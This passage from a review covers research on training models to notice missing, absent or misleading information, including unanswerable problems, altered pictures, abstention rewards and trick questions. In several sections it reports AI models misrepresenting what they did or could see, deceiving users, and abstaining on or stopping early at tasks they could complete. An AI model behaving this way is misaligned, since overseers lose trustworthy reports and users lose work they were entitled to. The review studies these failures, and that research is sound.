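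The retrained model improved on negative questions and in general ability without getting worse on positive questions. These gains can't all be attributed to the negative instructions, because LRV-Instruction also covers more tasks and has shorter answers than the data it replaced. The experiment that varied the ratio of positive to negative instructions is better evidence for the effect of the negatives.

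The gain was much smaller on the adversarial version of POPE. The rounded scores imply that the retrained model still said yes to nearly two thirds of the absent objects there, compared with about a quarter in the random version. GPT-4 had invented absent objects freely, with no instruction to choose the usual companions of what was in the picture, so the training data may have had too few counterexamples to that shortcut. (These POPE scores shouldn't be compared with InstructBLIP's above. The figures that Liu and colleagues give for other models closely match a harder version of the test, in which a program labels the objects.)

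### Better models and wrong labels

By 2025, many models did well on POPE, and errors in the test itself had begun to matter. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check the objects in all 500 photographs. Of the questions labelled yes, 9.3% should have been no and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those labelled no, 1.7% should have been yes and 4.3% were ambiguous. In one photograph, the original labels made the kind of mistake that POPE is meant to detect in models, listing a mouse and keyboard as a laptop.

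The table gives results with the corrected labels, averaged over the three versions of the test.

| Model | Said yes when the object was present | Said yes when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-4B | 95.3% | 5.4% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 93.4% | 3.9% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 99.0% | 13.9% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 86.7% | 3.4% |

The models differ in which error they make more often. InternVL2.5-26B almost never missed an object but accepted about one absent object in seven. PaliGemma-3B accepted few absent objects but rejected 13% of present ones, a mild form of over-rejection. Their F1 scores were similar (91.3 and 90.7).

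Researchers still use POPE, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026). However, it has no set of questions chosen to ask about objects that are present but unusual for the scene, which would be sound cases that look misleading. A model that had learned to deny anything out of place could do well on POPE's adversarial version and fail on these questions.

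### Pictures that contradict what a model expects

A neutral question can still mislead a model when the picture is unusual. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed and asked them to count. For the animal pictures, one model listed well-known species, and another drew each from the side and then added a leg. People kept the 91 pictures in which the extra leg was clear, 23 of birds with three legs and 68 of mammals with five. The models were asked plain questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Most earlier tests had used leading questions, so the wording might have caused a wrong answer.

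The whole test has 1,392 images, with each picture in three sizes. The table shows the average accuracy of five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Subject | Change to the familiar version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% |
| Logos on cars and shoes | A different number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
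| Chess pieces on a board | One piece removed or replaced | 26% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% |

The average over these six subjects is about 11%. Vo and colleagues report 17% because they include a seventh subject, optical illusions, where the questions are yes/no and the models scored about 51%.

All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. This confirms that they knew the subjects but not that they could count, since the usual number was the right answer. Other results suggest that expectation caused most of the errors on altered pictures. About 76% of all answers would have been right for the familiar version. On yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models scored 100% on the originals and 25% on the altered pictures. Removing the background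 raised the average score from 17% to 38% and halved the share of answers that followed expectation.

A simple classifier trained on the output of image networks like those in the models got the leg counts right 95% of the time, so these networks do not seem to be the main problem. Vo and colleagues conclude that the output contains the needed information but that the language model's expectations may override it. Writing the name of the subject on the picture, such as "Adidas" on a shoe with four stripes, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, which fits this explanation.

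Some of the pictures are hard. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so a perfect score isn't a fair target for every subject. An extra line on a Go board, for example, is much harder to notice than a bird's third leg.

Instructions to double-check the answer or rely only on the picture barely helped. Adding examples of altered animals to the prompt didn't help either, and some models' outputs included doubts about whether the examples were valid. Models trained specifically to count, including Molmo-72B and the small Moondream-2B, did better, averaging 36%. This suggests that ordinary counting data can weaken the shortcut, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

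*Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) gives more recent scores. It uses edited pictures in five areas and separates errors that match the usual version from other errors. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of answers that were right and the second is the percentage that matched the usual version.

| Model | Whether something is there | Counting | Fashion | Industry | Medicine |
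|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 / 36.5 | 15.1 / 84.5 | 44.3 / 54.5 | 85.1 / 14.5 | 31.5 / 66.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 / 36.2 | 19.5 / 73.7 | 42.6 / 56.0 | 67.3 / 32.3 | 41.5 / 56.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.4 / 23.1 | 13.0 / 85.8 | 27.3 / 72.6 | 53.6 / 46.1 | 33.1 / 66.4 |

All three models were weakest at counting, and when they miscounted, they mostly gave the usual number. Accuracy on the unedited pictures was generally high. These models date from 2025 and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the best models of October 2026 may do better.

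### Training on altered pictures

Image classifiers are a simple case because they only have to identify what a picture shows. A classifier may recognize a swan by its head alone and fail when the head is hidden, even though the neck and wings would be enough to identify it. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for this dependence during training and use it to make new examples.

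1. The classifier labels a picture, for instance of a goose, and a program picks a rival from the other likely labels, such as coot.
2. The program divides the picture into regions and selects them one at a time. It looks for regions whose removal moves the prediction from goose towards coot, and which on their own still look like a goose to the classifier.
3. It keeps a selection only if removing it narrows the gap between the two labels and leaves the picture recognizable as a goose.
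4. It fills the selected regions with blurred, low-detail or average colours. Training then uses both the original and the altered picture, and labels both of them goose.

Chen and colleagues report that the method improved a version of CLIP by 5.7% on ImageNet's ordinary pictures and by 18% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of object. But the right answer never changes in the method's training examples, so a classifier learns from them that a goose is still a goose when part of it is hidden. A model that counts legs has to learn instead that a small change to the picture can change the answer.

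Feng (2026), in *VC-OPD*, uses altered pictures to decide which words in an answer matter most in training. A small model writes an answer about a picture, and a larger one calculates how probable each word is, first with the original picture and then with a corrupted copy. If *v* is the original and *v*′ the copy, the score for a word is

log *p*(word | *v*) − log *p*(word | *v*′).

A word scores high if it depends on the picture, like the name of an angle in a diagram, while a stock phrase scores near zero. Training gives more weight to high-scoring words. A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way from a larger "teacher" model averaged 48.9% on seven tests of visual reasoning, compared with 46.6% after standard training from the same teacher. With a bigger teacher, the scores were 53.9% and 51.0%. Feng's method also starts with ordinary fine-tuning, which may account for part of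 the gain. The seven tests measure general ability in subjects such as geometry and counting, so they don't show whether the model would notice a fifth leg.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model rely less on what a question suggests. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), training on 440 images raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on "vision-grounded" questions from 21.5% to 39.3%. The training left the image network unchanged, so the gain came from the language layers. That fits the finding that image networks already hold the information needed to count legs. But the test had only 100 examples, of the same kind as the training data, and it varied the questions' wording, not the pictures' content.

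Training on altered animals alone could create a new shortcut. Every altered animal in the test by Vo and colleagues has exactly one extra leg, so a model trained on similar pictures could learn to add one to the usual number. It would then answer correctly for every altered animal but report five legs on every ordinary dog. To rule out this shortcut, both the training set and the test need ordinary animals and different kinds of alterations.

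Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, studied what happens when training covers only one side. In the test, models look at pictures of finished board games, such as noughts and crosses, and say who won or lost. They apply either the standard rules or reversed ones, under which three in a row loses. The boards are the same in both cases, so any difference in accuracy must come from the rules. Fourteen models averaged 67.1% with the standard rules and 52.5% with the reversed ones, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% with the standard rules and 76.4% with the reversed ones.

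Replacing "winner" and "loser" with made-up words almost closed the gap, with scores of 65.4% and 63.1%. Most of the gap returned when Alam added that one word meant a favourable outcome and the other an unfavourable one. So the models could apply the reversed rule fairly well when nothing in the prompt suggested winning. Alam saw a similar pattern after making some of the altered pictures from Vo and colleagues less familiar, by flipping them vertically or by replacing words such as "animal" in the question with "item". Training on either rule alone improved accuracy on that rule and lowered it on the other, but training on both improved performance more broadly.

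## Unanswerable problems in reinforcement learning

Developers widely use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The usual training problems all have answers. A problem with a missing condition is a misleading case because it looks just like them. SQuAD 2.0 similarly includes questions whose passages lack the answer.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied unanswerable problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. The "tax" is that a model abstains less often as its reasoning improves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning on ordinary maths and on 8% afterwards.

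### Turning a solvable problem into an unsolvable one

In one problem, someone writes down the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the list must run from 1 to 69 and the erased number must be 7. The unanswerable version does not say that the numbers start at 1, so the erased number could also be 37, for example, if the list runs from 27 to 44. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, the same model worked out that many lists fit and answered "I don't know".

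Song and colleagues made problems unanswerable in five ways:

- They deleted key information, such as the length of a sponsored race in which the donation depends on the distance.
- They made key information vague, changing "20 white pebbles" to "more than 20".
- They added an unrealistic condition, such as a machine that fills 30 cans every 0 minutes.
- They asked about something absent from the problem, such as the marbles of a person who was never given any.
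- They deleted the question itself, so that a problem about two sisters' ages ends with "How?"

OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the problems. It could choose how to change each problem or decline to change it. It was instructed to try solving each rewritten problem and to avoid giveaway words such as "unspecified" and "missing", because a model trained on the problems could otherwise learn to abstain whenever it saw those words.

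Two of the researchers reviewed 300 random samples and judged about 87% of o3-mini's problems to be properly unanswerable, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Even experts can find it hard to tell whether an olympiad problem lacks something needed to solve it, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 13% of o3-mini's problems were faulty, and when one of these still had an answer, training rewarded the model being trained for withholding it. People checked all 246 problems in the test set.

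### Why right answers alone never reward abstention

An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it correctly answers an answerable problem or says "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

| Problem | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | none exists | 0 | 1 |

If every training problem is answerable, *k* is always 1 and only right answers are rewarded. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess has at least a small chance of scoring 1. Training makes a behaviour more common when it scores higher than the model's other attempts. Abstention never does, so training never encourages it. Adding more answerable problems can't change this, however varied they are.

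### Replacing a tenth of the training problems

Song and colleagues trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. Each cell in the table shows the result without the unanswerable problems, followed by the result with them. The first three rows show the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and the other rows show accuracy on answerable questions.

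| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own unanswerable maths | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| UMWP (unanswerable word problems) | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| SelfAware (unanswerable factual questions) | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.16 → 0.35 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
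| MATH-500 (varied maths) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| Olympiad problems | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| Minerva (university maths) | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| AMC23 (maths competition) | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

Three of the four models learned to abstain on most unanswerable problems, and their accuracy on answerable ones usually fell by a few points. The largest losses were on AMC23, but it has only 40 problems, so a drop of 0.07 is about three problems. The five-point loss on GSM8K, which has 1,320 questions, is stronger evidence of a real decline. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely learned to abstain on maths problems, yet its accuracy on AMC23 still fell by 0.10, so abstention can't explain all the losses.

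These figures do not show how often the models abstained on solvable problems. For those, Song and colleagues report accuracy, which counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The best models got about three quarters of the olympiad problems wrong, so a model could abstain very often on that test without losing much accuracy.

They also tried other shares of unanswerable problems. The table gives approximate averages over the three unanswerable tests and the five answerable ones.

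| Model | Abstention at 0% and 1% | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | Accuracy at 0% | Accuracy at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | below 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.1 to 0.2 | above 0.8 | above 0.8 | above 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.75 | not stated | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

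The reward rule helps explain this pattern. Suppose a model estimates a probability *u* that a problem is unanswerable, and would solve it with probability *a* if it is answerable. Answering then earns (1 − *u*)*a* on average and abstaining earns *u*, so abstaining pays better when

*u* / (1 − *u*) > *a*.

If the model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, *u* is the share of unanswerable problems in training. At 1%, learning to abstain can add at most 0.01 to the average reward. At 10%, abstaining earns a higher average reward than answering on problems that the model would solve less than one time in nine, and at 30% on those it would solve less than three times in seven. At 50%, it does so on every problem that the model sometimes fails to solve. A large share of unanswerable problems therefore encourages a model to abstain on anything difficult, and three of the four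 models did lose accuracy at 50%.

The calculation does not explain why the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 30% when the others needed 10%. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows. After ordinary training, this model never abstained on the maths tests, so it may have produced too few abstentions for training to reward.

### Does the lesson carry over to factual questions?

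Song and colleagues conclude that their models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. Their main evidence is that training on maths also raised abstention on factual questions, such as where all aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on SelfAware reached 0.99. But they used only the 1,032 unanswerable questions in that collection, so a model that abstained on every factual question would score 1.00.

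The paper does not measure over-rejection on answerable factual questions. The experiments with other shares use the same eight tests, and the five answerable ones are all maths apart from some physics in the olympiad collection. Each of the three models that learned to abstain on maths could therefore have learned a rule such as "abstain unless this is an ordinary maths problem". The two Qwen models among them abstained more often on unanswerable factual questions than on the kind of problem they had trained on. The factual questions may be easier to recognize as unanswerable, but over-rejection would give the same result.

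The gain on UMWP is better evidence that the models had not merely learned o3-mini's style, because people labelled those problems. But it is not evidence of transfer to a new kind of trick, since Song and colleagues based their five methods on those in the study that introduced UMWP.

Every question also included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The results therefore don't show whether the models would abstain without that instruction, which real users usually don't give. The paper calls for tests in other fields, including law and medicine.

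### Reasoning models on a wider range of questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that combines 20 data sets, including SQuAD 2.0, and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, contain a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others lack necessary information, such as one that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable maths and science questions by removing everything before the final question from existing problems, and kept the complete versions as answerable cases.

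Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, than in the ordinary chat models each was built from. It was lower even in maths and science, the subjects the reasoning models had trained on. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but did not increase abstention, and reduced it on UMWP. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can represent internally whether a problem is solvable and still fail to abstain.

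These two models learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model series, allows a more direct comparison because a version was released after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised abstention on most kinds of question, but the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, lowered it. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions and suggest adding more.

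A system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that described when to abstain helped both reasoning models and ordinary ones abstain when they should, and they did not abstain much more often on answerable questions. So these models had some ability to abstain that they did not use by default. Over-rejection was uncommon in this generation of models. The scores are somewhat noisy because another language model judged which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

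### Questions with no correct option

A multiple-choice question implies that one of its options is right. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, that's not an option*, tested models on questions from which they had removed the right option. In the simplest case, a model is asked what 0 + 0 is, given only 1 and 4 as options, and told to reply only with A or B. A response succeeds if it points out that neither option is right or gives the right answer anyway.

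The table shows success rates on such additions for models whose developers released more than one stage. The prompt gave no hint that the options might be wrong.

| Model | Base model, after pretraining | After instruction tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99 | – | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | – | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80 | – | 39 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92 | 12 | 100 |

These models all got at least 86% right when one option was correct, so poor arithmetic does not explain the low scores. Góral and colleagues conclude that training a model to follow instructions can weaken its judgment. But part of the effect may simply be that a base model, which has had little training in following instructions, writes out the sum and ignores the instruction to reply only with a letter. When the researchers removed that instruction, the success rate rose.

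DeepSeekMath-7B's last training stage was reinforcement learning on maths problems, and its score rose from 12 to 100. This need not contradict Song and colleagues, because giving the right sum counts as a success here, and rewarding right answers trains a model to do that. When a problem has no right answer, the same reward can only train a model to guess.

Warning models that the answer might not be among the options helped some far more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from about 0% to 99%, while GPT-4o stayed below 1%. The size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement suggests that the prompt matters as much as the training. Both models are now old.

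Góral and colleagues also tested 50 volunteers on 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. The volunteers averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary questions and 2.02 out of 3 on the others, and 14 of them missed all three. The paper says that over 80% of the participants struggled, but these scores imply that at most 21 of the 50 missed any of the three. The researchers also checked 50 examples from a public preference dataset and found that more than 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. They suggest that such data may teach models to accept bad options, but they did not train a model on corrected data to test this.

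### What "I don't know" should earn

Under Song and colleagues' rule, a model scores no lower for abstaining on a solvable problem than for answering it wrongly. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) used Song and colleagues' problems with a stricter rule, and about 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Answering "I don't know" loses 1 point on an answerable problem. On an unanswerable one, it earns 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if the model also correctly identifies what is missing. A model that always abstained would average −0.4 even if it identified every gap, whereas one that always answered could never average below zero.

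The penalty also changes when it is worth abstaining on a single problem. If the model would solve a problem half the time, abstaining has the higher expected reward under the original rule once the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds one third. Under the new rule, that chance has to exceed 60%, even if the model is sure to identify what is missing. Unlike Song and colleagues, Liang and colleagues also count how often a model says "I don't know" to answerable questions. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model abstained much more often on unanswerable questions than the model they started from and still did well on answerable ones. The model also had supervised fine-tuning on similar questions from AbstentionBench, so these results can't all be attributed to the reward.

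Other rules reward abstention on any question the model is likely to get wrong, whether or not it has an answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and "I don't know" scores an adjustable amount *v*. A model with probability *p* of being right averages 2*p* − 1 by answering, so abstaining scores higher when *p* is below (1 + *v*)/2. The model should therefore answer when it is more likely right than wrong if *v* = 0, but only when it is at least 75% likely to be right if *v* = 0.5.

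A model does not necessarily apply such a threshold to each problem separately. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this using only solvable grade-school maths problems and a small model that got 70% right when it answered. A right answer earned *r*, a wrong answer earned nothing, and "I don't know" always earned *b*. The training algorithm samples eight responses to each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. On average, it therefore favours answering when *pr* is greater than *b*, where *p* is the probability of a right answer, and abstaining when *pr* is smaller. With *r* = 1, the turning point should be at *b* = 0.70.

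A run collapsed if the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems. No run with *pr* greater than *b* collapsed, but every run did when the reward for "I don't know" was high enough. In these collapsed runs, the model declined many problems that it could have solved, so its abstention no longer depended on whether it knew the answer.

Rewarding models too much for finding faults can also cause over-rejection. In another of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, two models had to say whether a short program was correct. Calling it correct always earned *b*, and calling it buggy earned *r* if the model gave an input on which the program failed. When *pr* was twice *b*, the models accepted correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times *b*, they accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs, even though calling a correct program buggy never earned anything.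 The researchers' explanation is that updates that make the answer "buggy" more likely for faulty programs also make it more likely for correct ones.

They suggest starting with a generous reward for the response that takes real work, then reducing it once the model succeeds more often. On logic puzzles, a model trained this way still gave honest verdicts on at least 67% of the cases at stake after the reward was reduced. When the same model was trained at the reduced reward from the start, that rate fell to between 4% and 15%. They did not report trying this schedule on "I don't know" responses.

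### Infeasible tasks in OpenAI's training

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says that it gave the reasoning version of the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks required network access that the model did not have. In other tasks, web-browsing tools were switched off or returned errors, or an important part of the request, such as an image, was missing.

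The table compares the model with o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model. The first three rows give the share of responses that misrepresented what the model had done or could see, so lower is better. The missing-image test uses questions about charts with all the charts removed.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible coding tasks | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Broken browsing tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
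| Missing images | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AbstentionBench, share of unanswerable questions where it abstained | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The improvement was largest on the tests that closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which covers many other reasons to abstain, the model still answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined. The two models differ in much more than these training tasks, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the tasks. The card has no matching figure for how often the model wrongly declined feasible tasks.

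OpenAI also estimated how often the models deceived users in ordinary use. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of the new model's. About a fifth of the flagged responses in a validation set were false alarms.

Later work suggests that unreliable tools are still a problem. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, 2026) found that current methods of improving reasoning also make models more likely to hallucinate about tools. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeats the deception tests and adds one for requesting unnecessary confirmations, which OpenAI had seen GPT-5.1 Thinking do. Such requests are a mild form of over-rejection when the user has already given the model everything it needs.

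### Abstention in current models

By late 2026, some leading models abstained far too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about how land has changed, which they investigate with satellite images and other tools. Models can answer "insufficient evidence" to any question, but that is correct for only 12 of them, each of which the researchers ran three times. The table also shows how often models gave this answer to questions that required them to recognize something or compute it from the data.

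| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions | Abstained on computable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra looks slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 on the unanswerable questions alone, but it also declined more than a third of the recognition questions, usually after two tool calls and without viewing an image. When GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra answered such questions, they typically made five to ten calls. The unnecessary abstentions therefore seem to come from stopping early rather than from looking at the evidence and finding it unclear.

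*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports less favourable results from testing eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the right option present and once with a wrong option in its place. With the right option present, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49% and GPT-6 Astra on 63%. Replacing the right option raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and Astra (11.1 points).

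A model that always identified the right option would show an increase of 100 points. Some abstentions with the right option present may have been reasonable, since these are specialist questions and a model should abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer. But the same lack of knowledge would prevent it from detecting that the right option was missing. This may be why models did so much better on the satellite questions, where they could look for the missing evidence instead of relying on prior knowledge of the answer.

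## Trick questions as training data, and familiar puzzles with changed conditions

An unanswerable maths problem lacks something needed to solve it, whereas a trick question may be complete but suggest a wrong answer through its form or a familiar detail. "How many eyes does the sun have?" calls for a number, so a model that follows its form gives one. The right response is to reject the false premise that the sun has eyes. The premises of the car-wash question are true, but the short distance suggests the wrong answer, walking.

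Two studies trained language models on trick questions. The first, in 2023, paired every trick question with a matching sound question. The second, in September 2026, used 72,000 trick questions without matching sound questions and tested whether the training also made models harder to fool with disguised harmful requests.

### False premises and their sound twins

In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) first tried false-premise questions on the large models of the time. GPT-3 answered yes when asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, but no when asked whether tigers lay eggs. They concluded that models already had the knowledge to reject such questions but failed to use it, because false-premise questions are rare in ordinary text. MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, was an exception in their examples because it answered that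 tigers do lay eggs.

The researchers then built a data set called FalseQA. Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 questions with obvious false premises, each starting from a suggested word. Given "software", for example, one annotator asked for a piece of software developed by Edison. The annotators then changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true, such as by replacing Edison with Bill Gates. They also explained what was wrong with each false-premise question and answered the corrected version.

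The twins make it harder for a model to succeed by recognizing the annotators' style. But not every edit was small, so some accidental cues probably remain. For example, a question about where a tennis match was "launched" in the 1200s became one about where the French Open took place in 2021.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models to tell the two kinds of question apart, a task on which guessing would score 50%. With 256 training pairs, all the models they tested with at least 2.7 billion parameters scored above 70%. (The paper's introduction gives the threshold as 1 billion.) With all 1,187 training pairs, MACAW-11B reached 86.6%, while the smallest model, OPT-350M, reached 65.1%. The researchers estimate that an average person would get almost all the questions right.

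This resembles the grammar experiments described earlier, in which models had already learned the right feature in pretraining. Larger models usually know more, so their higher scores fit the same explanation, but they may also learn new tasks faster. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find out whether the remaining errors came from missing knowledge.

### Ordinary questions do not replace the twins

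A model also has to handle ordinary questions, so Hu and colleagues trained MACAW-11B to label each question as tricky or not, and then either explain the fault in a tricky question or answer an ordinary one. In some runs, they mixed ordinary science questions into the training data, a technique called data replay. The table shows how often the model flagged each kind of question as tricky. The figures for sound twins are calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall. The last column gives F1 for answers to ordinary questions, measured by word overlap as in reading comprehension tests.

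| Training data | False premises flagged | Sound twins flagged | Ordinary questions flagged | F1 on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 9% | 1% | 0% | 55 |
| 256 pairs | 81% | 23% | 24% | 24 |
| 256 pairs and ordinary questions | 72% | 16% | 2% | 30 |
| 1,187 pairs | 89% | 15% | 13% | 32 |
| 1,187 pairs and ordinary questions | 86% | 12% | 1% | 49 |

After training on 256 pairs alone, the model rejected almost a quarter of ordinary questions, although half of its training questions were sound. The rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points. Replay nearly eliminated these errors and restored much of the lost quality in the answers. But with the full training set, replay only reduced false alarms on the sound twins from 15% to 12%. The model seems to have learned from the replayed questions what ordinary questions look like, which helps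 little when a sound question looks like a trick. A test that used only ordinary questions would have missed most of the remaining over-rejection.

Hu and colleagues also prompted larger models to do the task, without changing their weights. With no examples in the prompt, one version of GPT-3 flagged 98.5% of the false-premise questions. Its accuracy across both kinds of question was only 53.2%, so it must also have flagged about 92% of the matching questions with true premises. With two example pairs in the prompt, it flagged 88% of the false-premise questions and about 38% of the true-premise ones.

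All of these test questions came from the same annotators as the training questions, so the study doesn't measure transfer to other kinds of trick question. It also predates current chat models. Hu and colleagues note that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released shortly before their paper appeared, already handled such questions well.

### A teacher that knows the trap

In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Huawei wanted trick questions to teach models a more general habit. They call the usual failure "routine compliance", in which a model follows the most familiar line of reasoning without checking whether it fits the user's goal. Their main example is the car-wash question. They hoped that a model trained to look past the short distance in that question would also look past the harmless framing of a harmful request.

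Their questions came from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online forum where people post deliberately absurd questions. One might ask whether deleting all the wrong answers makes homework completely correct. The researchers started with 81,700 posts written up to April 2023, used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write an analysis and an answer for each, and kept 72,000 after filtering. About a third of these depend on ambiguous wording and a fifth on replacing one concept with another. Most of the rest involve common sense, wordplay or figures of speech taken literally.

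In ordinary fine-tuning, a model would learn to reproduce the written answers word for word. Wang and colleagues instead used on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. The training works as follows:

1. The researchers make two copies of a model. The teacher stays fixed, and training changes only the student.
2. The student receives the question alone and writes its own response.
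3. The teacher receives the question with a note that describes the trap, the correction and the right answer. It then goes through the student's response and assigns probabilities to every possible next token at each point.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities at each point towards the teacher's.

Suppose the student has written "The car wash is only 50 metres away, so you should", and gives a probability of 0.8 to "walk" and 0.2 to "drive". The teacher's note explains that the car has to be at the car wash, so the teacher gives 0.9 to "drive". Training therefore makes "drive" more likely at that point. Where the note makes no difference, the two copies already give nearly the same probabilities, so training changes little. After training, the student has to answer without a note.

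This method allows many wordings of a right answer, because the student learns from its own responses. But besides a warning, all but three of the 72,000 notes state the main conclusion, and 69,994 include the whole reference answer. The student may therefore have picked up some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's knowledge and style as well as a habit of looking for traps.

### The overlap condition

Wang and colleagues offer a theory of when this training should help with disguised requests. They divide the information in a question into meaning, which includes the user's real aim, and surface features, such as wording and framing. A disguise changes only the surface features, so a model that responded only to meaning would represent a request internally the same way with or without the disguise.

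The different traps in the training data vary the surface in certain directions, and training can teach the model to ignore those directions. The lesson should carry over if a new disguise changes the surface in the same directions. In a simplified linear model, the average change *D* that a disguise causes in the internal representation satisfies

*D* ≤ ρ [ (cos α / κ) √(*E*/μ) + *L* sin α ].

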